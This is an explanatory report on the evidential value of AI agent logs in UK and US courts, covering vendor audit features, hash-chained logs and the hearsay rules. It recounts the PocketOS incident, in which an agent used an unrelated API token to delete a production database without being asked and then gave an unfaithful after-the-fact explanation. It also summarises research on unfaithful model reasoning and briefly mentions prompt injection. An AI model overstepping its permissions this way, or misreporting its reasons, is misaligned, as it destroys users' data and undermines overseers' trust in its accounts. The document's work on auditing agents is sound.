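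Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption. In the classic version, quoted by Green (2023) in *Computer says guilty*, courts presume that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on reform, if the defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked.

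Defendants may struggle to obtain that evidence. Academics in the Probable Futures project object that defendants cannot realistically rebut the presumption, and that it undermines the presumption of innocence. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which the ministry had requested, calls for more resources so that the defence can properly challenge claims of reliability. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked ministers how people could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

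It is less clear how far the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. Solicitors Journal points out that the Post Office had argued for the change in the law and then no longer had to prove that Horizon worked. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist's post on the Post Office Scandal blog, says there is no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Both can be true because a prosecutor does not need to quote a presumption that nobody challenges. New Law Journal says that changing the presumption would not protect defendants from a party that misleads the court, though it would put more onus on whoever supplies the evidence.

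The Forest Gate statement suggests that section 69 could have had only a limited effect. Fujitsu was already supplying witnesses to vouch for its data, and many courts would probably have been satisfied with an employee's assurance. The defence would still have needed the fault reports to test that assurance.

### Attempts at reform

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

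In February 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by proposing an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. By March, Baroness Chakrabarti had replaced this with a proposal to abolish the presumption. Under her version, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister had sent him examples of stricter systems abroad, such as France's, where a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He also understood that the minister preferred to act through court rules, which he feared would leave the presumption in place. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister replied (Parallel Parliament).

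The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, took up the subject on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The objection is serious because almost every prosecution now involves some computer output. Members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts were meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption. The committee had planned to put them in the hearsay part of the rules, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which it made on 29 June, left that part unchanged.

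### Where an agent's log would fall

The Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, such as evidence from Horizon and automated fraud detection. It wants to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, emails between people, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

An agent's trace contains both kinds. The partner's typed instruction is a recorded communication. The agent's summary, which left out the price, is generated text. The email accepting the $48,000 quote is harder to classify, because it looks like ordinary correspondence but a model wrote it. An "approved, 14:31" entry records a click, but software determined the entry's wording and the name attached to it. The ministry's list of generated evidence includes automated reports based on what people enter into handheld devices in hospitals, and an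 approval log resembles those reports. If a court had to classify the trace as a whole, generated evidence would be the better fit.

Splitting the trace up would be more useful, because two different kinds of error can affect an entry. The log may accurately record a wrong output, as when the agent treated $48,000 as within budget, or it may lose or misattribute a correct one. Horizon had both kinds of error. A rule that exempted "merely recorded" evidence could miss the second kind, since a branch transaction also looked like a simple record of what somebody had done at the counter.

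Criminal law already deals with part of the problem. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. An agent's report that a purchase was "within the $50,000 budget" would depend on the outdated email, so a prosecutor could not use the report to prove the budget without proving that the email was accurate.

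The consultancy's dispute would be civil, however, and the ministry's call for evidence covers only criminal cases. Arbuthnot asked the minister to pursue the matter in the civil rules as well. Until those rules change, a client who disputes the consultancy's trace in an English court would need some evidence of a fault before the consultancy had to prove that its software worked. The best places to look for that evidence would be the vendor's error reports and the list of accounts with permission to edit the trace, so the client's lawyers should ask for both at the start.

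## The PocketOS database deletion: what agent products record today

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent came from Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

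Two of these companies have published their accounts of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X, which included the command the agent sent and the explanation it wrote afterwards, but no log of the session. Railway responded four days after the deletion with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Abdelwahab. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had replied to ABC News's request for comment.

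### From a login problem to a deleted volume

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. It then found an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a one-line request to delete a storage volume that held the production database.

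| Step | Who reports it | Record that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task in staging | Crane | Instructions typed into Cursor |
| Credential mismatch | Crane and the agent's explanation | Error message returned to the model |
| Token found in an unrelated file | Crane; Abdelwahab places the token on the user's machine | Tool call that opened the file |
| Request to delete the volume | Crane and Abdelwahab, who print the same command | Railway's request log and the Cursor session |
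| Loss of the volume | Crane and Abdelwahab | Railway's storage records |
| Guess that only staging would be affected | The agent's explanation | None |

The deletion request is the best-supported step, because two companies with opposing interests published the same command. The evidence for the earlier steps is mainly Crane's account. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway's servers received only the final request, so Railway had no independent evidence of what led up to it unless PocketOS shared the session. The nine-second figure in most headlines would also need checking, since Crane does not give the start and end timestamps.

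### Where the founder and the cloud provider differ

Crane writes that he created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. He adds that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower tokens, including some tied to a single project, but Crane's had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Much would depend on what the screen showed when Crane created the token, as it would with the partner's click at 14:31.

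Crane and Abdelwahab also differ over the backups. Crane believed the agent had destroyed them along with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Crane had good reason to believe the interface, but it was wrong. Railway recovered all the data, so a claim for three months of lost reservations would have failed two days later.

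A claim for the disrupted weekend might be stronger. On Saturday morning, rental customers turned up at businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which were stored outside the deleted volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. In his post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane quotes Cooper's reply to a public message that Crane had sent within ten minutes of the deletion. Later in the same post, Crane complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The original timestamped messages would show how much of the delay followed a clear request for help.

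### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane describes this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

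Parts of the agent's explanation can be checked against other records. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a full transcript would show whether any tool call had opened it. It also quoted a rule from its standing instructions, which Crane says was consistent with Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own project rules. But the rule forbids destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code, and the deletion request to Railway was not a git command. A lawyer could argue that the rule was also meant to prevent deletions like this one, but the agent's admission does not settle whether it was.

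No record can confirm the agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like any explanation requested after the event, the reply was new text, presumably generated from the earlier conversation and Crane's question. Like an outsider reading the transcript, the model could describe the earlier tool calls accurately because they were in its input, but it had no stored memory of its reasons for making them. Crane's question also implied that something had gone wrong, which made an apology likely whether or not the reasons in it were true.

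Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple case of a false explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

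The reasoning a model writes before answering can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed account is not necessarily more accurate.

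Both experiments used older models on much simpler tasks, so their percentages cannot be applied to Opus 4.6 at PocketOS. But the experiments show that a fluent explanation can omit or misstate the cause of an answer. The agent's reply to Crane is useful as a list of things to check in the transcript, but poor evidence of why the agent sent the request.

### What Cursor keeps

Cursor's audit log would not have recorded the deletion. *Compliance and Monitoring* says the log is available only on Cursor's Enterprise plan and covers administrative events such as sign-ins, new API keys and changed settings. It never includes prompts, agent output or generated code. With this log, a company can prove who gave a developer access to Cursor, but not what the developer's agent did.

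Cursor tells customers to record development activity with hooks. A hook lets Cursor run an outside program at defined points in the agent's work, according to a guide to auditing coding agents from the software company Elastic. Customers can also opt in to having Cursor export conversations to their own systems, and the audit log records when a team turns this export on or off. That entry could help a court determine whether a missing transcript was lost or the team had never arranged to keep it.

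Cursor stores the transcripts and machine snapshots of agents that run on its own cloud computers. According to a reply in the forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, customers could archive these sessions but not delete them, and could not yet set a retention period. A customer in that position cannot promise its own clients that a transcript will be deleted by a certain date or kept until then.

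Records of user approvals are also weak. In *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, a Cursor user complained that the product kept no exportable record of the actions an agent proposed or whether the user accepted them. Another participant suggested recording the proposal, the decision and the completed action separately, each with the same identifier and a hash of the action's parameters (a short code that changes if the parameters change). The software would check the hash again just before acting and stop if it no longer matched.

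In the consultancy's case, this design would have blocked an agent that got approval for a $40,000 order and then tried to place one for $48,000. It would not have fixed a summary that left out the price, because a fingerprint is not evidence of what the partner saw.

### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic offers a fuller record for its own agents, though some of it is recent. Its Compliance API lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve records. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that the API, audit logs and data exports all left out activity in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. On 11 August it released a way to retrieve transcripts of sessions on users' machines with Claude Code, its coding agent, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs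 Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The API now covers Cowork as well.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says a transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's responses, and the tool calls with their results. For a deletion like PocketOS's, it should therefore include the command and Railway's reply. The transcript leaves out the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of the available tools, and images and PDFs. Each tool input and each text entry in a result are limited to 10,000 bytes unless the person exporting the transcript asks for more. A lawyer who needs a long document the agent read should ask for the larger limit, about a megabyte.

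Anthropic builds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers. They cover the exchange between the user's software and Claude, and Anthropic cautions that they do not prove what happened on the computer. If a tool reported deleting a file, the transcript would include that report, but proof that the file was gone would have to come from the computer.

| Record | Who can read it | Default retention | Main omission |
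|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor audit log | Customer's administrators | Customer can copy it to its own storage | Everything the agent wrote or did |
| Anthropic audit log | Organisation's owners | Exports cover the past 180 days | Text and titles of chats |
| Anthropic local-session transcript | Holders of a compliance key | Six years, unless the customer sets another period | Reasoning, system prompt, tool definitions |
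| Claude Code's copy on the computer | Anyone who can open the user's files | Up to 30 days, adjustable | Protection against edits by the user |
| Cowork event export | Whoever runs the customer's collection system | Set by the customer | Full content of tool results |

Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes a list of events, such as sign-ins and the creation of conversations, with identifiers in place of the conversation's text. Anthropic says Claude Code saves the separate copy on the user's computer as plain text, with a default limit of 30 days. A developer could alter or delete that file, so a firm that expects to rely on it should keep a copy where the developer can't access it.

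The six-year default applies only to sessions that Anthropic has captured. Capture requires the customer to have switched on the Compliance API, which only the organisation's primary owner can do, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Sessions that ended before capture began will not appear, so a firm that first turns on the API after the session in which its agent deleted a database has ended will not find that session in the record.

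The API does not return Claude Code sessions that run on cloud infrastructure, reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or use a key from Anthropic's developer console. It also omits local sessions for customers who have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data. Depending on where an engineer runs the same agent, the session could therefore leave a transcript that is kept for six years or no transcript at all.

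The API would not have helped with PocketOS even if Anthropic had released the session transcripts before April, because the transcripts cover Anthropic's own products and Crane's agent was a Cursor product that used an Anthropic model. The API also provides no prompts or responses for the Claude Platform, the service through which developers build Claude into their own software. In such cases, the first place to ask for records is the company that built the agent.

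### Approval events and a shared format

Anthropic's session transcripts do not list approvals, which appear in a separate stream that uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of software activity between systems. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reports that Cowork's events show whether each action was approved manually or automatically. These events share a user identifier with the Compliance API, so an investigator can match an approval to the conversation around it.

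A customer has to set up this stream before it is needed. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork sends no events until an administrator gives it an address to send them to. Sessions started on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* also warns that the stream does not replace audit logging for compliance. In a contract dispute, it may still hold the only evidence that nobody approved an action by hand because the user had chosen a mode that approves actions automatically.

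OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give such records common field names for details such as the model requested, the model that answered, the conversation and the tool call. This lets a firm compare agents from different vendors without first translating each log. By default, the conventions leave out the text of messages, which may be private, so a company can follow the standard and still have a trace that doesn't include the instructions given to the agent.

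Microsoft splits its records similarly. According to its 2025 documentation, audit entries for Copilot, its workplace assistant, were held in a compliance suite called Purview and identified the user, the time, the application and the files Copilot had used. The standard retention period was 180 days. Prompts and responses were stored in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff could search for them separately. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had left some of Copilot's file reads out of customers' audit logs.

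OpenAI's compliance interface lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers copy conversations into their own archiving systems, and workspace administrators choose how long ChatGPT keeps them. An archive outside OpenAI is safer if a client may question the work years later. In all these products, the most useful evidence depends on a setting the customer must choose in advance.

### Whose name is on the action

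Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from a person at a command line or an automated script. The token proved that the sender had access to the account but did not identify the sender. Railway's request log might have looked much the same if Crane had typed the command himself, so only records from his computer or from Cursor could show that an agent sent it.

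Agents that work in a browser create the same difficulty for websites. Anthropic notes that when Claude uses a browser on a person's computer, the traffic appears to the site's operator to come from that device, even when the person is steering the session from a phone. A supplier's record that "the partner's computer" placed an order would therefore be weak evidence that the partner placed it. Elastic adds a security reason to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's. An attacker can plant instructions in a file that an agent later reads, and investigators then need to know whether a person typed a command or a model generated it.

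One remedy is to give the agent its own account. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the messaging service Slack, acts in shared channels through service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* treats the log that each connected service keeps under that account as the authoritative record of what the agent did. Such a log is also held by another company. A separate account can have narrower permissions than the user's account, and an administrator can shut it down without locking the user out.

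If many people share an agent, giving it a separate account creates a new gap, because the account doesn't show who instructed the agent. If the consultancy gave its purchasing agent its own mailbox, the laboratory's copy of the acceptance would show that the agent sent it, but any of 12 partners might have given the instruction. The log needs to name both the agent and the person who instructed it. Cursor records both parties for one kind of delegated access. When a service account's key creates a temporary token for a team member, the log entry names the key as the actor and the member in the details. For some other events, the log shows only "unknown" if Cursor cannot identify an actor.

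*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain that such records would have to cover, from the human user through the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents, to the service that carries out the request. The paper reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

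Surapani and colleagues also separate authentication in the computer-security sense, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the sender was allowed to make it. PocketOS's token passed both checks at Railway because the account had the power to delete volumes, but nothing tied that power to the task in staging. Hyrax similarly criticises Anthropic's session transcripts because they cannot show that anyone had properly granted the access an agent used. To prove that, a firm must keep the history of the permission, including who created the token, for what purpose, and with what limits.

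### Why running the agent again may not settle it

Giving the agent the same task again may not settle the argument, because the agent can act differently each time. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely options with some randomness. A small difference early in a session can lead to a different tool call, whose result then affects the steps that follow. On a second attempt, the agent at PocketOS might stop and ask for the right password.

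Turning off the randomness does not always make a model repeat its answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model at temperature zero, the setting that always takes the most likely option, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server groups requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Customers of commercial services normally cannot make that change.

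The systems an agent acts on also change. Until the week of the incident, Railway's API deleted a volume immediately. It now holds the volume for 48 hours so the customer can undo the deletion. The same command would therefore have a different effect today. A faithful rerun would need a copy of the old API as well as the old model, the old files and a token with the same permissions.

Repeated runs can still help show whether a careful company should have foreseen the accident, though not what happened in the original session. If an expert rebuilt the PocketOS setup with dummy data and the agent deleted a volume in five runs out of 100, that would be evidence of a risk that testing could have revealed.

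Either use requires the original configuration, including the exact model version, the randomness settings, the agent product version, the system prompt, the project's rules and the tool definitions. The firm also needs the approval mode, the permissions in force, and the versions of any files and outside services the agent used. Anthropic's example transcript lists the model beside each response, but transcripts omit the system prompt and tool definitions, so a customer has to get those elsewhere. Project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, and a reader could mistake a standing rule for something the user typed that day.

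Settings need timestamps too. In Cowork, a change to network access applies only to sessions that start after it. If an administrator blocked a website at 14:00 and the agent reached it at 14:16 in a session that began at 13:50, the administrator's log would make it look as if the block had failed. The session's start time would show that the old setting still applied.

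## Tamper-evident logs and how US courts admit them

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each controlled part of the evidence of how an agent deleted PocketOS's database, and a company that controls a log can usually edit it. Software can make later edits detectable by storing a hash with each entry. A party that offers a log with this protection in US federal court has to satisfy the ordinary rules on authentication and hearsay, because no special rule exists for such logs.

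### How a hash chain works

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a fixed-length code called a hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always produce the same hash, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash.

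Suppose the consultancy's system logged three events from the $48,000 purchase. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10, partner sets limit of $40,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:16, agent accepts quote of $48,000 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:31, partner clicks "approve" | a94b | e205 |

A month later, an administrator changes the price in entry 2 to $40,000. An auditor recomputes the hash from the altered text and 7c1e and gets 51d8, which does not match the stored a94b. If the administrator has also replaced the stored hash with 51d8, the auditor finds the mismatch in entry 3, which still lists a94b as the previous hash. To hide the change, the administrator must also put 51d8 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes 3f60.

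The log is consistent again, but it contains the wrong price. An ordinary computer could rebuild a log of three million entries the same way in minutes. The auditor can detect the rebuilt chain only by comparing 3f60 with a copy of e205 that the administrator could not reach.

### Signatures, timestamps and anchors

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from an entry with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. If an outside logging service signs each entry, the consultancy's administrator cannot produce a valid signature for an altered one. If the consultancy holds the key, the administrator may be able to alter the entry and sign it again. A signature identifies a key rather than a person, just as PocketOS's token identified an account.

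A timestamp authority is a service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It does not receive the entry itself. If an authority stamped e205 at 15:00 on the day of the purchase, the consultancy could not later pass off 3f60 as the final hash from that afternoon. The stamp proves that the log existed in that form by 15:00, but not that the agent accepted the quote at 14:16.

Anchoring means giving the latest hash to an outside party, or publishing it where the log's keeper cannot change it. The consultancy could email the hash to its client every evening. The client would learn nothing from it about the consultancy's other work. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one anchored hash covers the whole log up to that point. Fujitsu held both Horizon's archive and the checksums that protected it, so an outsider had to trust Fujitsu for both.

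### A proposed common format

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard format for agents' logs, partly to help companies meet the EU's logging duties. Each record has 12 mandatory fields. They identify the record, the session, the agent and its version, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. A "trust level" from L0 to L4 describes how strong the proof of the agent's identity is. Another field states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last two contain the previous record's identifier and its hash, which the software computes as follows:

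prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a set of rules for writing a record in exactly one way, so that differences in field order or spacing do not change the hash. "Hex" is the notation that writes the hash as 64 characters.

Every session begins with a record that has no predecessor and should list the agent's tools and settings. The session should end with a closing record that contains a single hash of all the earlier hashes, and that hash is convenient to anchor. If the agent crashes, the software must insert an error record to mark the gap. When one agent hands work to another, the handoff record names the second agent and can list the constraints on it. In the consultancy's case, an entry reading "maximum $40,000" would show that the first agent had passed on the limit.

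The August 2026 version added the field that shows when the software wrote the record. An entry written after a payment cannot prove that anything checked the payment first. The draft therefore requires the software to record a refusal before the action would have run and, for high-risk systems, to write a record before any payment. It also recommends that, from L2 upwards, a separate component such as a gateway write the log, because an agent that writes its own log could leave things out.

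Sharif works through a £500 payment that produces six records in 1.21 seconds, from the start of the session through sanctions screening and approval to the close. The records show the amount and the policy the agent applied, but not who received the money. The recipient is presumably among the payment parameters, which appear only as a hash. The format does not allow raw inputs and outputs in the log, for privacy reasons, so firms that need them must store them in a separate system.

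This is a serious limitation in a dispute. The hash could confirm that a copy of the acceptance email kept elsewhere was exact, but it could not restore the email if the consultancy had lost it. The privacy protection also has a weakness, because someone who knew the whole message except the price could try different prices until the hash matched.

The format also has no dedicated field for a person's routine approval. The closest equivalent is an escalation record, which shows who received the request and can include a hash of the context they were given.

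When privacy law requires a deletion, the software replaces the record's content with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so auditors can still check the rest of the chain. A dishonest firm could use the same procedure to remove an awkward record, though the log would record the deletion and the firm's stated reason.

*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The current version expires on 19 February 2027. Its heading lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the March version by Sharif listed it as an individual submission with no intended status. The IETF considers it inappropriate to cite such drafts except as "work in progress". A service contract that required "the IETF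 standard for agent logs" would therefore refer to a standard that does not exist.

Other drafts compete with it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses handoffs between agents. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own trail. A firm that needs a log now would do better to specify the fields it wants than to wait for one of these drafts to become the standard.

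### A tested design and its cost

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that records more of what a dispute would need. For the consultancy's purchase, its eight fields would contain:

- the email the model proposed to send
- the result of any check against a spending limit
- who approved the action, when, and the prompt they saw
- the email the software actually sent
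- the laboratory's response
- the sources the agent had retrieved
- the versions of the agent's software and tools
- which agent had delegated the job, and with what authority

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because vendors may prohibit customers from logging it.

The prototype chains the events and also groups them into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests. It hashes the events in a batch in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The recorder then links the batches:

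R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

M_t is the root of batch t, R_{t−1} is the linked hash of the previous batch, and ∥ means the software joins the two before hashing them. Only R_t and a pointer to its predecessor go onto a public blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. The consultancy would need to supply only an event's record and about seven hashes to prove to its client that the event belonged to a batch, without supplying the other 99 events.

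A firm can also encrypt each event's content with a separate key, which lets it show an auditor some events without revealing the others. A court order to hand over a batch's key could defeat this, because anyone with that key can compute the key for every event in the batch.

The researchers tested the protection by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain alone revealed all the reorderings and 90% of the edits and deletions, but missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contains its hash. Adding the Merkle trees revealed those changes too. Only anchoring exposed a fork, in which the keeper has two versions of the log that are each internally consistent.

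The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software then had to sign the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the dollar figures will vary. Even the higher estimate is about 7 cents per event, so cost is a weak reason not to anchor a log of $48,000 purchases.

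Smaller batches give better protection. At one event per second, someone who took over the computer could rewrite up to 100 seconds of unanchored entries. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cheaper network's price to about $23.

The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find relevant records. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. This comparison overstates the recorder's advantage, because the researchers wrote the queries themselves and used an unusually basic log for comparison. But the labels add little overhead, and they would help an auditor review a year of purchases even if nobody had tampered with the records.

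The researchers did not test the blockchain against simpler anchors. They accept that a timestamp authority may be cheaper and easier for parties who agree on one beforehand. A consultancy and its client can agree on one in the engagement letter. A blockchain is more useful for companies whose agents deal with each other without such an agreement.

### Errors that a chain preserves

If the software had wrongly recorded a price of $40,000 at 14:16, the chain would have protected the wrong figure. Horizon's checksums had the same weakness.

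A chain cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder either. If the agent had accepted the quote from a mailbox that the recorder did not cover, the log would have shown no gap, because the software numbers only the events it receives. The laboratory's copy of the email would have exposed the omission. An investigator should therefore compare even an intact chain with records held by other people.

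The firm keeping the log can also rebuild the chain before anchoring it. If it anchors once a month, it has up to a month to rewrite its entries. A missing anchor is useful as a warning only if someone outside the firm is watching for it. The firm might also anchor two versions from different accounts and later produce whichever suits it. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to publish in advance which account it will use for anchoring.

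### Getting the trace authenticated

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party authenticates an item by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. This threshold is low, and a party can meet it under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". For the consultancy's trace, an engineer could explain how the recorder captures events and then recompute the hashes. A matching anchor from the day of the purchase would make the evidence much stronger, but the rule does not require one.

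The phrase "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) makes the rule sound like a test of reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the Texas Law Review's website, a 2025 memo to the rules' drafters discussed this confusion but warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Since 2017, parties have often been able to replace the engineer's testimony with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which parties usually authenticate by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash. Under both rules, a qualified person signs the certificate, and the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

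The hash in a 902(14) certificate proves only that the copy matches what was on the computer when someone copied it. If an administrator had altered the original a week earlier, the hashes would still match, but an anchored hash chain can expose the alteration. The PDFs in *Peck v Chung* would have failed a hash comparison with the vendor's files, because conversion changes the data even when nobody changes an entry.

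A 902(13) certificate does not settle whether the information is accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that the opponent can still object that the output is unreliable.

Generative AI has made it easy to fabricate a plausible log. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for disputes over such fabrication but has not proposed it for adoption. Under the draft, the opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, and an ordinary certificate would no longer be enough by itself.

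Few judges have needed such a rule so far. In a survey, 15 of the 931 responding judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. But OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). If nobody can tell from a log's contents whether it is genuine, a hash that an outsider received before the dispute becomes much more valuable.

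### Three kinds of entry in one trace

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does to assert a fact, so the prevailing view is that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay.

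A federal appeal court applied this distinction to a map in *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Prosecutors used a Google Earth image to show that border agents had arrested the defendant inside the United States. The court held that a pin the program had placed and labelled automatically was not hearsay, but said that one a person had placed and labelled would have been. Under the same approach, lawyers have to separate the parts of a trace that software generated from the parts a person wrote before they can say which rules apply to each.

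| Entry | Example | Hearsay? | Main thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event written by software | "Message sent, 14:16" | No | The logging system worked |
| Person's message | Old email giving a $50,000 budget | Yes, if offered to prove the budget | An exception applies |
| Model's conclusion | "No laboratory would do this for $40,000" | Probably not | The conclusion is reliable |

Whether an entry is hearsay can depend on why a party offers it. The old email is hearsay if the consultancy offers it to prove that the budget was $50,000, but not if the consultancy offers it to show what was in the agent's input, because then the figure does not need to be true. The email accepting the quote is not hearsay either, because its words matter as an acceptance, whether or not they assert anything true.

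The main exception for company files is Rule 803(6), the business-records exception. It admits a record made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that person supplied, if the company regularly makes and keeps such records. The opponent can still exclude the record by showing that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. A partner's routine note that the client had agreed by telephone to a higher budget might qualify, though the client's own words could need a separate exception. An outsider's email does not qualify just because the consultancy saved it.

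An intact chain would help the consultancy answer a claim that someone had altered the note afterwards, but not if the partner had written the note for the lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might also prepare business-records evidence for the software's event entries, in case the judge treats them as hearsay.

An agent's summary can contain both a machine's output and a person's statement. If the summary reports that the laboratory promised results in three weeks, the promise is still the laboratory's statement. The consultancy should not be able to avoid the hearsay rule by having a model repeat what someone else asserted.

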